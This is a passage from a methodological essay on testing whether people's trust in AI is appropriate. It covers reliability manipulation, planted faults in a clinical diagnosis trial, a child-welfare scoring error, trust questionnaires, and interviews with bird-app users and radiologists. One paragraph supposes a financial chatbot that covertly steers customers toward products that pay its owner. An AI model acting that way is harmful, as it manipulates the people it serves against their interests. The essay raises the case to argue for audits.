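Researchers who lack a full set of correct answers often still know something about how good an AI is. They may know that one version is worse than another, that a fault produced a particular prediction, or how some of the cases turned out. Each of these allows a test of whether people's trust is appropriate, though a weaker one than a full set of answers would allow.

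### Changing how reliable the system is

A researcher can set how often a system fails and check whether people's trust changes accordingly. De Visser and colleagues used reliability levels of 100%, 67%, 50% and 0%, and Chen and colleagues used levels from 60% to 90%. If people trust a system that is 60% reliable as much as one that is 90% reliable, their trust can't be appropriate for both.

Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that researchers can't tell whether transparency made trust more appropriate unless they vary trustworthiness in this way. He says that in most studies, researchers ask people to rate their trust in a model and treat an increase as a success. But if a model is worse than people assume, a good explanation should lower their trust. For trust to be appropriate, Miller also requires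 that the model's trustworthiness cause it. Testing people on a less accurate system would show whose trust had matched the first system's trustworthiness only by coincidence.

The argument is convincing for trust in a system as a whole. It has less force against experiments that measure how well people discriminate between an AI's right and wrong answers, because even a single AI's answers vary in how far people should follow them.

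Miller suggests adding random noise to a classifier to make it less accurate. A hospital could use this method on unverified archived scans by checking whether radiologists rely less on the noisy version of a program than on the normal one. It would still need some verified scans to confirm that the noise had made the program less accurate.

Miller also describes how to measure reliance in such studies. In a design that Huber and colleagues used, participants get to know two agents, one better than the other, with or without an explanation technique. They then choose which agent will do each task, without seeing the agents' answers. If the explanations help, people should choose the better agent more often. However, this tests only whether people can rank the agents. Someone who always picks the better agent might get better results by working alone. In another design, each participant gets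 to know only one agent and chooses between using it and doing the task themselves.

Even in the second design, trust can move in the right direction and still be far too low or too high. Suppose people working alone are right 70% of the time. Half of them are given a good agent that is right 90% of the time, and half a poor one that is right 60% of the time. They should delegate every task to the good agent and none to the poor one. The table shows two hypothetical explanations, assuming that people are no better than chance at choosing which tasks to delegate.

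| | Delegated to good agent | Delegated to poor agent | Difference (points) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 70% | 0 | 73.5% |
| Explanation A | 40% | 20% | 20 | 73.0% |
| Explanation B | 95% | 75% | 20 | 75.8% |
| Ideal | 100% | 0% | 100 | 80.0% |

With both explanations, people rely on the good agent more than the bad one by the same amount. With explanation A, they use the good agent so little that they score slightly worse than they would without any explanation. With explanation B, they hand three-quarters of their tasks to an agent that performs worse than they do. If a study reported only the difference in reliance, both explanations would look successful.

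People can also learn how reliable a system is without changing what they do. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system brought people's confidence closer to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. But in a 2008 study of an aid for identifying targets in combat, people who knew the aid's reliability trusted and relied on it more than people who didn't. Whether the added reliance was appropriate depends on how good the aid was compared with the people using it.

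### Planting errors

Researchers can also plant a fault in an AI, so that they know why some of its predictions are untrustworthy. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan did this in a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure. The accounts included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

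The trial's registry record, reproduced as trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three faulty models:

- one always rated heart failure as highly likely if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more
- one always rated pneumonia as highly likely if the patient was 80 or older
- one always rated COPD as highly likely if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray

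Each clinician saw two patients without AI, three with normal predictions and three with predictions from one of the faulty models. Each faulty model still gave normal predictions for the other two diagnoses. The AI scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. When a score was above 50, about half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed.

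| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal predictions | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Normal predictions and heatmaps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions and heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from biased predictions by an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval of −2.7 to 7.2. They clearly didn't undo all the harm, but they might have undone more than half of it or made it slightly worse.

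The heatmaps showed the model focusing on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a trade publication, that her team had thought these explanations were obvious and was surprised that clinicians still relied on the predictions. The clinicians may not have known what a sound heatmap looks like, whereas the Siemens factory workers had a picture of an intact product for comparison. Specialists who read X-rays all day might have done better.

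The Hospitalist also reports that biased predictions lowered accuracy mainly by making clinicians diagnose illnesses that patients didn't have. One would expect this mistake, because all three faults make a model predict an illness too readily. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether heatmaps help when an AI misses an illness.

The trial counted a diagnosis as right if it agreed with a "reference label". No single test shows why a patient's breathing failed, so reference labels have to come from expert judgment. For an earlier model, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues had doctors review the full hospital records of 1,618 patients, including each patient's response to treatment (*Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning*, 2021). The doctors rated how likely each diagnosis was on a four-point scale, and the researchers averaged the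 ratings when a patient had more than one reviewer.

The reviewers often disagreed. The table includes Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Diagnosis | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 78% | 0.47 |
| Heart failure | 79% | 0.48 |
| COPD | 94% | 0.56 |

(Few patients had COPD, so two doctors who almost always answered "no" would agree most of the time by chance.)

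If the trial's labels were about as uncertain, some of the clinicians marked wrong were probably right. This matters less when comparing clinicians with and without heatmaps, because the researchers assigned heatmaps at random and used the same labels for both groups. Random label errors would mainly have made any real benefit look smaller.

Planted errors show only how people respond to errors of a similar kind. Each faulty model failed on one recognisable kind of patient, but a clinician who saw three predictions from it had little chance to notice the pattern. A clinician who used the same model for months might have a better chance. Faulty models also supplied half of the AI predictions that clinicians saw, probably a far larger share than in a working hospital.

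Researchers can also write a patient's case themselves, so that they can know the diagnosis without waiting for an outcome. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors talk to a simulated patient, which GPT-4o plays from a script with fixed symptoms and examination findings. The researchers measure over-reliance by tracking how often doctors submit a diagnosis that matches a wrong suggestion from an AI. The adjudicators are blinded, which should stop them from favouring diagnoses made with the AI's help. The researchers chose difficult cases to put doctors under strain, though, so the rate of over-reliance in an ordinary clinic could be quite different.

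### Errors found in a working system

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded when a technical fault introduced errors into a tool that helps decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It would be unethical for researchers to introduce such errors deliberately.

The county introduced the tool in August 2016. It uses official records to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home or become the subject of another call, and it shows staff a score from 1 to 20. If the score for placement is 18 or more, the tool marks the call for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to reject it.

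The fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so the tool showed some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated the scores with corrected inputs and found that most were the same as the scores staff had seen, or close to them.

Staff investigated 66% of all the calls the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They also seemed to compensate for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher, and about 30% of the rest.

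The 57% isn't a rate of over-reliance. Staff investigated about 45% of calls overall, both before and after the county introduced the tool, so they would probably have investigated many of the wrongly marked calls anyway. The researchers couldn't estimate how many, because they couldn't reproduce the fault in data from before the tool was in use.

The results also don't prove that staff noticed the wrong scores. Someone who ignored the tool and judged every call from the records would also investigate more of the calls that it had underrated. Staff don't seem to have ignored the tool completely, because after it was introduced they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved a mandatory mark according to the recalculated scores, up from 58%. But among these calls, the rate was about the same whether the displayed score was high or low, so it's hard to say how much of the rise came from the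 scores themselves.

Staff had good information apart from the score: they had heard the call and could look up the county's records, which still contained the correct values. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool didn't explain its scores or show its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from checking the original records. The study couldn't test this because it had no group with explanations. Its results show that people can reject a tool's mistaken scores without any explanation, probably because they have other evidence.

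This evidence is about the scores, not the children's true risk. A score counts as wrong here if it differs from the one the same model would have produced with the right inputs, but that recalculated score could still be wrong about the child. It predicts placements and further calls, which depend on what officials and neighbours do as well as on how a family treats a child. The recalculated scores may also include some hindsight, since details such as which adult is recorded as the perpetrator can change as a case develops.

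The investigation results are closer to what the county cares about. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted the family for services in more than half of the underrated calls that staff investigated, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile. But accepting a family is another official's judgment, and nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the calls that staff rejected.

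Public reports of AI failures are another source of evidence from working systems. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label whether each of 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database involved over-reliance, defined as relying on an AI without adequate checking or supervision. An incident counted only if all three models agreed, and one of the researchers then validated the labels. The definition concerns how people behaved, so it can be applied without knowing the right answer for every decision. Incident reports can show that over-reliance causes harm, but not how common it is, because people rarely report accepting an AI's answer without checking when nothing went wrong. The three models could also make the same mistakes about what counts as adequate checking.

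### Calculating a range when some outcomes are missing

When researchers know only some of the outcomes, they can still calculate a range of possible results, as in the bail example. Suppose users followed an AI's advice in 100 cases, and researchers know the outcome in 60 of them. If the AI was right in 45 of those 60, its accuracy across all 100 cases is between 45%, if it was wrong in all of the other 40, and 85%, if it was right in all of them. This range is wide, but calculating it requires assuming only that the 60 known outcomes are correct.

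Further assumptions or checks narrow it:

| What researchers assume or find out about the 40 cases | AI's share of right answers in all 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% to 85% |
| The AI was right as often as in the known cases | 75% |
| The AI was right no more often than in the known cases | 45% to 75% |
| The AI was right in 60% to 90% of them | 69% to 81% |
| Researchers verify 20 at random, and the AI was right in 14 | 59% to 79% |

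A researcher who ignores the missing cases gets the 75% figure. It is wrong if the reason an outcome is missing is related to whether the AI was right. Suppose the 100 cases are scans that a program called normal. If the hospital learns about patients mainly when they come back with symptoms, the known cases will include more than their share of missed cancers, and the program's true accuracy will be above 75%. If patients who fall ill tend to go to another hospital, it will be below 75%.

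The assumption that the AI did no better on the unknown cases than on the known ones is reasonable if difficult cases take longer to settle. It is false in the first hospital, because the patients who come back are the ones the program got wrong. A researcher might take the range of 60% to 90% from the AI's accuracy in earlier tests, but its accuracy on the unknown cases could fall outside that range if those tests didn't cover cases of that kind.

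Verifying a random sample is the safest option because it works regardless of why outcomes are missing. The range of 59% to 79% allows for every possible result in the last 20 cases. If the researchers also use the sample to estimate those results, the range narrows to roughly 67% to 79%, with 95% confidence. But some outcomes can't be verified at all, such as what a detained defendant would have done if released.

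The Allegheny figures show how wide the range can be. After the county introduced the tool, staff investigated about 45% of the calls that they could choose to investigate or reject. Of the investigated calls, 44% led to services or joined a case that was already open. So about 20% of all the calls on which staff had a choice are known to have had one of these outcomes, and the figure would be 75% if every rejected call would have had one too. If rejected calls were no more likely than investigated ones to have such an outcome, the range shrinks to between 20% and 44%. This assumption seems plausible, since staff were trying to pick the most serious calls, but it would fail if the worst abuse were also the hardest to detect.

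To judge whether users followed the AI in the right cases, researchers need to know how often it was right both when users followed its advice and when they rejected it. Suppose users rejected its advice in 50 cases, 30 of which have known outcomes, and the AI was right in 10 of those 30. If the missing outcomes resemble the known ones, users followed the AI in 82% of the cases where it was right and 43% of those where it was wrong, so discrimination, the difference between these rates, is 0.39. Without that assumption, discrimination could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.62, so users may have followed wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice.

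Testing an explanation is harder still, because researchers must compare two uncertain figures. Suppose a second group sees explanations and also follows the AI in 100 cases. Researchers again know 60 outcomes, and the AI was right in 51 of them. The known cases suggest that explanations raised the accuracy of the advice people followed from 75% to 85%. Without assumptions about the missing outcomes, the effect could be anything from a fall of 34 percentage points to a rise of 46.

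Assigning explanations at random helps because the groups with and without explanations should then start with similar cases. But explanations can change which outcomes researchers see. If heatmaps lead radiologists to order more biopsies, the hospital will have confirmed diagnoses for more patients in the heatmap group, including some with less suspicious scans. The patients with confirmed diagnoses would then not be comparable between the two groups, even though the full groups were similar at the start.

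## Questionnaires after the experiment

Asking people what they think of an AI takes far less work than verifying its answers or planting faults in it. Mehrotra and colleagues list missing ground truth as a problem in their summary table, and in the same row they recommend surveys or interviews after the experiment, in which participants say how trustworthy the AI seemed. They don't explain how these impressions could make up for the missing right answers.

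Both the problem and the remedy closely match passages in Miller's paper, but those passages concern different experiments. He mentions missing ground truth when discussing a design in which researchers pick individual cases because they know whether the AI got them right. He suggests surveys and interviews for a design in which each participant has used two agents and can describe how they differ. Researchers using that design already know which agent is better, so Miller's surveys add to partial ground truth, whereas the table lists them as a remedy for having none.

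### How trust scales work

Questionnaires are the main way to measure trust in AI. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites a review which estimated that 89% of publications measure trust this way. Among the papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, about 40% used people's ratings to judge whether trust was appropriate, 26% used their behaviour and 20% used both.

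The most popular scale is one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. It has twelve statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues found that people's trust and distrust were almost exact opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95. Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve into a single score, while others score trust and distrust separately.

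The choice matters, as two hypothetical radiologists show:

| | Average of the 7 trust ratings | Average of the 5 distrust ratings | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Second radiologist | 3.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

The first user has seen the program do well on fatty breast tissue and badly on dense tissue, so she has reasons both to trust and to distrust it. The second started using it this morning and has little reason to do either. The single score makes them look the same, although the first probably understands the program much better.

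The newer Trust Scale for the AI Context comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by Hoffman and colleagues. It has eight statements, most of them taken or adapted from older scales. They include "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable" and the only negative statement, "I am wary of the [tool]". Hoffman and colleagues argued that the scale must be reliable because its statements overlap with those of older scales that had tested well. Scharowski and colleagues reply that borrowed statements don't guarantee a good scale, and that someone has to test the new combination.

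Researchers also change the wording of established scales, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do this and that few check whether the altered scale still works.

### Whether the scales measure trust

In a first test in 2023, Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann used an AI that estimated property values. The newer scale fitted people's answers well and the older one acceptably, but only after the researchers removed some statements. The AI always behaved well, so the test couldn't show whether people would give a bad AI lower ratings.

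Scharowski and colleagues therefore showed 1,485 Americans two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. In each pair, one system worked well and the other failed. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown.

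Both scales passed some of the basic tests. On the older scale, people's answers to the seven trust statements rose and fell together, as did their answers to the five distrust statements. The ratings also separated the good systems from the bad ones by a wide margin:

| | Good chatbot | Bad chatbot | Good car | Bad car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.57 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| Distrust (1 to 7) | 2.31 | 4.81 | 2.90 | 4.95 |

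This is good evidence that the ratings respond to how an AI behaves, but only when people can see for themselves that it has failed. Everyone who watched the bad chatbot already knew that the sky isn't brown, so in effect they had the ground truth. The result gives no reason to expect that patients would give lower ratings to a chatbot that confidently misdescribed a rare disease.

The participants also had nothing at stake, since they were watching recordings of someone else's car or chatbot. Miller argues that trust requires some vulnerability to the AI's failure, as do Mehrotra and colleagues, and Lee and See include vulnerability in their definition of trust. On that view, the participants were rating how trustworthy the systems looked, and an actual passenger might have answered differently.

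The researchers also tested whether the older scale measures one attitude or two. A model that treated all twelve statements as measures of a single attitude fitted the answers poorly on all three statistics they relied on. A model that treated trust and distrust as separate attitudes met the usual standard on two of the three. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, which is strong but considerably weaker than the one Jian and colleagues had found. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report separate scores for trust and distrust and never to combine them.

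Scharowski and colleagues found some support in people's feelings for treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes. Positive feelings while watching had a correlation of 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and if the two were exact opposites, those figures would be the same size. But some people tend to give high numbers to every statement, which would produce the same pattern. Scharowski and colleagues also acknowledge that people sometimes misread negative statements, so distrust may look like a separate attitude partly because of the wording. Reporting two scores is still sensible, because a single score can be calculated from them later.

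### What a rating leaves out

Trust is appropriate when it matches the AI's trustworthiness, but a trust scale measures only trust. Mehrotra and colleagues propose a survey on how trustworthy the AI seemed, which gives only users' opinions of its trustworthiness. If radiologists rate a program 6 out of 7, it may be excellent, or they may be overrating a poor one.

In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), for example, participants judged loan applications in an online game with an AI's recommendations, then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Average trust was 2.98 among people who saw no explanations, 3.51 among those who saw which features mattered most, 3.87 among those who saw more detailed explanations and 4.22 among those who could question the AI. Sunny concludes that interactive and contextual explanations significantly increase trust.

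Only 15 people took part, so each of the four groups had about four members. Sunny reports that this was enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but detecting one would take more than 200 people. The averages are best treated as an illustration.

The study included what Miller asks for, one AI known to be good and one known to be bad. The good one was right about 90% of the time. Sunny randomised 40% of the answers the bad one learned from, and it was right about 65% of the time. Every participant used both, so the ratings could have shown whether explanations helped people tell them apart. But the paper reports only ratings averaged across the two. The next table gives three invented sets of ratings that would all produce roughly the published averages.

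| | Good AI | Bad AI | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Interactive, first possibility | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Interactive, second possibility | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Interactive, third possibility | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 | −0.4 |

In the first case, explanations made people trust everything more. In the second, they helped people see which AI was better, and in the third, they misled people. According to Sunny, participants who could question the AI had the most confidence in its reliability "particularly with the Good AI system", which fits the second case. But Sunny also remarks that people were more accepting of the bad AI when they could understand or challenge its reasoning, which would be a reason for concern. The paper describes experts' trust as calibrated across both systems but doesn't give their ratings. The game recorded every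 decision, so the data could also show whether people followed the good AI more often, but the paper doesn't report this.

Publishing the separate ratings would show which AI people trusted more, but not whether they trusted either one the right amount. In the second possibility, trust in the bad AI still rises from 2.9 to 3.5, and nobody can tell whether 3.5 is too much trust for an AI that is right 65% of the time, because no point on the scale corresponds to 65%. In the videos, too, the good chatbot made no mistakes and received a trust rating of only 4.57 out of 7, which could be too low or could be sensible caution after a few easy questions. Mehrotra and colleagues say that questionnaire results in general are hard to compare directly with a system's reliability.

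The wording of the statements makes the problem worse. Sunny used a version of Hoffman's scale, which includes the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Someone who knew that the good AI was right 90% of the time should disagree, so being well informed would lower their trust score. Another statement is about whether the tool works quickly, so a faster computer could raise that rating without making the recommendations more accurate.

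Users' opinions can't replace the missing benchmark either. A researcher could ask people to rate both their trust and the AI's trustworthiness, and count trust as appropriate when the two ratings match. But in the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, these ratings had a correlation of 0.93, so nearly everyone's trust would have counted as appropriate however badly the AI performed. Opinions about individual answers are not much more useful. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read language models' explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

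### Ratings and behaviour

A survey might still be useful if it predicted what people do. The evidence is mixed, but mostly discouraging. In the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, the correlation between trust and use of the explanations was 0.26, so trust accounted for only about 7% of the variation in use. People's ratings of their own reliance had a higher correlation, the 0.425 given at the start.

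*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group as the video study, describes a sharper mismatch between ratings and behaviour. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. In a 2025 experiment with an AI that people could question in conversation, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju found that higher trust did not lead to appropriate reliance. Buçinca and colleagues warned in the title of a 2020 paper that subjective measures can be misleading when evaluating explainable AI. In their later experiment on meals, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance.

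Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues measured both reported trust and how often trust was appropriate in their study of calorie estimates. The explanations that raised reported trust most were not the ones that most often made trust appropriate, so a researcher who had only the questionnaire would have picked the wrong kind of explanation.

Hussein and colleagues had people supervise a swarm of robots and fill in a trust questionnaire at intervals. Their results supported the idea that a system's reliability affects people's trust, which in turn affects how much they rely on the system. Asking repeatedly may have helped show this, since a single rating at the end has to cover the whole task.

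A weak correlation between trust ratings and reliance doesn't prove that the questionnaire is bad, because reliance has causes besides trust. If the two matched perfectly, we would have reason to suspect that the questionnaire had measured reliance instead of trust. Scharowski and colleagues recommend measuring both and warn against inferring one from the other.

Confusing trust reported on a questionnaire with acceptance of an AI's predictions can make findings seem to conflict when they don't. Lai and Tan reported that heatmaps and examples increased people's trust in an AI that spotted fake hotel reviews, which they measured as the share of its predictions that people accepted. Cheng and colleagues reported that explanations of a university admissions algorithm improved people's understanding but not their trust, which they measured with a questionnaire scale. Both findings could be true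 of the same system, because people may accept more of its predictions without rating it as more trustworthy.

Even a perfect correlation between questionnaire ratings and reliance would not help with the problem of missing ground truth. The ratings would predict how often people follow the AI, which researchers can already see from the record of participants' choices, but not which of those choices were right.

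### When the user's goal is the standard

So far, the right answer has been a fact about the world that the user doesn't know. But sometimes the standard for judging the advice depends on the user's own goals and experience, and a survey can then provide evidence about the standard itself. If someone asks a chatbot to help plan a holiday they will enjoy, researchers need to know whether they enjoyed it, and nobody is better placed to report that. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measures of this kind for over-reliance, such as whether people met their goals, whether they regret following the advice and how they fare later.

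I think this is the strongest argument for Mehrotra and colleagues' recommendation, but it supports a different survey from the one they describe. Asking people at the end of an experiment how trustworthy the AI seemed is not enough. The nurse who moved into software on a chatbot's advice can't say an hour later whether she regrets it, and by the time she can, she may have forgotten which parts of the advice she followed.

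Her report also covers only the path she took, so if she is happy in software, she still doesn't know whether she would have been happier in nursing. Luck can make someone regret sensible advice, for example because the economy got worse, or be pleased with foolish advice. And if the conversation changed what she values, she judges the outcome by her new values.

Random assignment addresses the problems of luck and of not knowing how the alternative would have turned out, at least for groups. Suppose researchers randomly choose half of a chatbot's users to receive sources with its career advice, then ask all users a year later whether they are satisfied with what they decided. If 68% of those who got sources are satisfied, compared with 60% of those who didn't, sources probably improved people's decisions by their own standards. The study would need about 560 people in each group to have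 an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. It would show whether people were better off with sources as a group, but not whether any particular person was right to follow the advice. It also wouldn't solve the problem that sources might change what people want.

Ratings can also cover honesty and good intentions, which accuracy figures leave out. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 38% of the papers in their review treated appropriate trust as a match between a system's perceived and actual ability, and they want researchers to give more attention to integrity and benevolence. The scale by Jian and colleagues already includes statements about deception and integrity. A financial chatbot could be right about every product it describes and still recommend the ones that pay its owner most. Its accuracy record wouldn't reveal this, but a customer who felt steered might mention it in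 a survey.

But customers can only report what they notice, and skilful steering goes unnoticed. In one of the reviewed studies, Jensen and colleagues found that people saw a system as more benevolent when it looked more human, although its appearance had nothing to do with its purpose. To learn whether the chatbot serves the customer's interests, someone has to examine how its owner earns money and whether that affects its recommendations. The survey is more useful for comparing customers' trust with the results of such an audit. If customers rate the chatbot's intentions highly and the audit finds that it favours expensive products, their trust is clearly inappropriate, even if every figure the chatbot quotes is correct.

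### What to ask, and when

The simplest improvement is to ask for answers in the same units as the figures they will be compared with. A radiologist could estimate how many of the next 100 cancers in fatty tissue the program will catch, and how many of the next 100 in dense tissue, instead of rating "The tool is very reliable" from 1 to 5. The true figures in the earlier example were 95 and 60. If she answers 85 for both, she trusts the program too little on fatty tissue and far too much on dense tissue, and a single trust rating would not show either mistake.

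Checking her estimates still takes verified scans, but a sample is enough. If several people estimate the same program's accuracy on the same scans, the spread of their answers sets a minimum for their average error, even when none of the scans have been verified. Suppose five radiologists estimate 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. Their answers differ from the middle one, 80%, by an average of 11 points, so their average error is at least 11 points whatever the true accuracy is. If explanations reduced this minimum to 3 points, the radiologists would agree more closely, but they could still agree on the wrong number, so a small spread is not evidence of appropriate trust.

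A survey can also reveal people who act against their own judgment. When participants disagree with the AI, a researcher can ask them how likely they think each answer is to be right before they make their final choice. A person who gives their own answer a 75% chance and the AI's 25%, then submits the AI's, is inconsistent in the sense of Mehrotra's definition of appropriate trust. The researcher can detect this without ground truth. Some participants will have a good reason, such as a hospital rule that they must follow the program, so it is worth asking them why they chose the AI's answer.

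If the study includes two systems known to differ in quality, the researchers should ask participants which is better and by how much, as Miller originally suggested. If it uses a trust scale, they should keep the original wording where they can, report trust and distrust separately, and give the results for each system.

Timing affects the answers too. A third of the user studies that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed measured trust only once. A rating before people use the system shows what they expect, and ratings during the task show whether they adjust their trust after the system fails. The final rating should come before participants learn their score, since a good result could make them think better of the AI regardless of how much it helped. Frequent questions might make people more careful, which researchers can check by omitting the questions for a randomly chosen half of the participants.

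Questions about honesty and good intentions may need to be asked at different times. Mehrotra and colleagues draw on a theory of trust between people by Mayer and colleagues, who propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship and that people form a meaningful view of someone's benevolence only as the relationship develops. If that holds for AI, participants could judge whether a chatbot seems honest after one session, but it would make more sense to ask whether it has their interests at heart after several weeks of use.

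## Interviews and field observation

A radiologist who rates a program 6 out of 7 may study the red patch on every scan or never look at it. The rating can't show which, but she might mention it in an interview, or a researcher sitting beside her might notice. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend interviews as well as surveys, but only three of the 46 user studies in their review relied on interviews, thinking aloud or co-design, in which users help to design the system. The participants in all three were experts, in medicine, transport and the military.

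### How the methods work

In most interviews about AI, the researcher prepares questions but also follows up on the answers. Questions about particular cases tend to be more useful than general ones like "Do you trust it?" because they give the person something definite to remember. For example, a researcher might ask a radiologist, "When did you last overrule the program, and what did you look at first?"

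In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work. In field observation, researchers watch people do their ordinary jobs, sometimes for months, and ask about what they see. An observer might notice that a doctor always closes the AI's explanation after a second, a habit the doctor might not think to mention.

The researchers then label passages in their notes and transcripts by topic, such as "checked another source" or "trusted the developer". They compare the passages under each label and look for patterns and exceptions. This takes much longer than averaging ratings. Miller says that interviews give richer insight than questionnaires but still show only how much people think they trust a system. Ideally, he would combine interviews and questionnaires with a measure of reliance.

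### How users of a bird app check its answers

For *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a free app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. They chose people with varying knowledge of birds and AI, and spoke to each for about an hour. They read five transcripts to form initial ideas, chose a theory of trust to organise those ideas, and then labelled all 20 transcripts.

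Most participants trusted the app and thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten. This estimate seems realistic, since one of the developers said in 2016 that the app identified good photos with about 90% accuracy. Many also trusted the app because it came from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, a respected research institute, and one participant assumed it was accurate because so many people used it.

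Reputation and popularity can't help anyone decide whether the app has identified a particular bird correctly. For that, participants described other methods:

| What they considered | What they did | What they needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Doubted the app when it named a bird that was rare in the area | Which birds live there |
| Difficulty | Doubted it on small brown birds, many of which look alike | Which birds are hard to tell apart |
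| Resemblance | Compared their photo or recording with the app's reference examples | Little, though it helps to know which features matter |
| Other evidence | Looked for a bird that the app had identified by sound | How to recognise the bird by sight |
| Other people | Asked experienced birdwatchers | Nothing about birds |

Some participants ignored any identification they couldn't confirm, even though they trusted the app in general. One never relied on the sound feature alone to add a bird to their personal records. Three participants who knew little about birds said they couldn't judge how accurate the app was. One of them said it had been perfect as far as they knew, but that they didn't know enough to notice mistakes.

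The reference photos and recordings seem to have served the same purpose as the picture of an intact product in the Siemens factory, because they gave people something to compare with the AI's answer. The interviews also covered explanations that Merlin didn't offer, using the mock-ups described in *Help Me Help the AI* (2022). Reactions to a mock-up show what people expect to find useful, but not whether they would read an explanation when a bird is about to fly away.

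The study's evidence on how people check the app's answers has a similar weakness, because the researchers relied on participants' accounts and didn't watch them check or examine records of their use. A participant may remember spending an evening on one warbler but forget accepting 50 other identifications at a glance. All the participants were also active users, so the study missed anyone who had stopped using the app because they distrusted it.

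### Clinicians and AI advice

Watching people at work avoids some of these problems. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz et al., 2022) studied three departments of a large American hospital where radiologists used AI tools to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and estimate bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgment, with no explanation, which left the radiologists less certain.

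The lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgments. They had developed ways of questioning an output by trying to relate it to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments did not question outputs in this way or use the AI's results in their decisions.

Behavioural measures would miss part of this difference. A radiologist who rejects the AI's advice after re-examining the scan and one who rejects it without looking again get the same score for self-reliance. But the study doesn't show that the lung radiologists relied on AI more appropriately. If the tools in the other departments were poor, ignoring them may have been sensible. Accuracy figures for the tools might not have settled this. Lebovitz and colleagues argued in 2021 that the labels behind such figures can be open to dispute.

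In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked primary care clinicians to help design a tool that recommends antidepressants. They concluded that such tools should offer explanations on demand for cases where the advice departs from standard care. In a short appointment, a detailed explanation of every recommendation would probably go unread. They also recommended designing the tools for patients and clinicians to use together.

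The design study identified when clinicians would want an explanation, but finding out whether one might mislead them required an experiment. Jacobs and colleagues published one the same year. They gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and compared their treatment choices with those of experts. The AI's recommendations did not detectably improve the clinicians' choices, and wrong recommendations with brief, easily understood explanations made them worse.

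Kim and colleagues describe a case study by Widder and colleagues of engineers who used an autonomous programming tool in a high-stakes workplace. The engineers' trust depended on the tool's transparency and ease of use, their social surroundings, and their organisation's procedures. An experiment in which each participant works alone would leave out the last two influences.

### Comparing a comment with logged decisions

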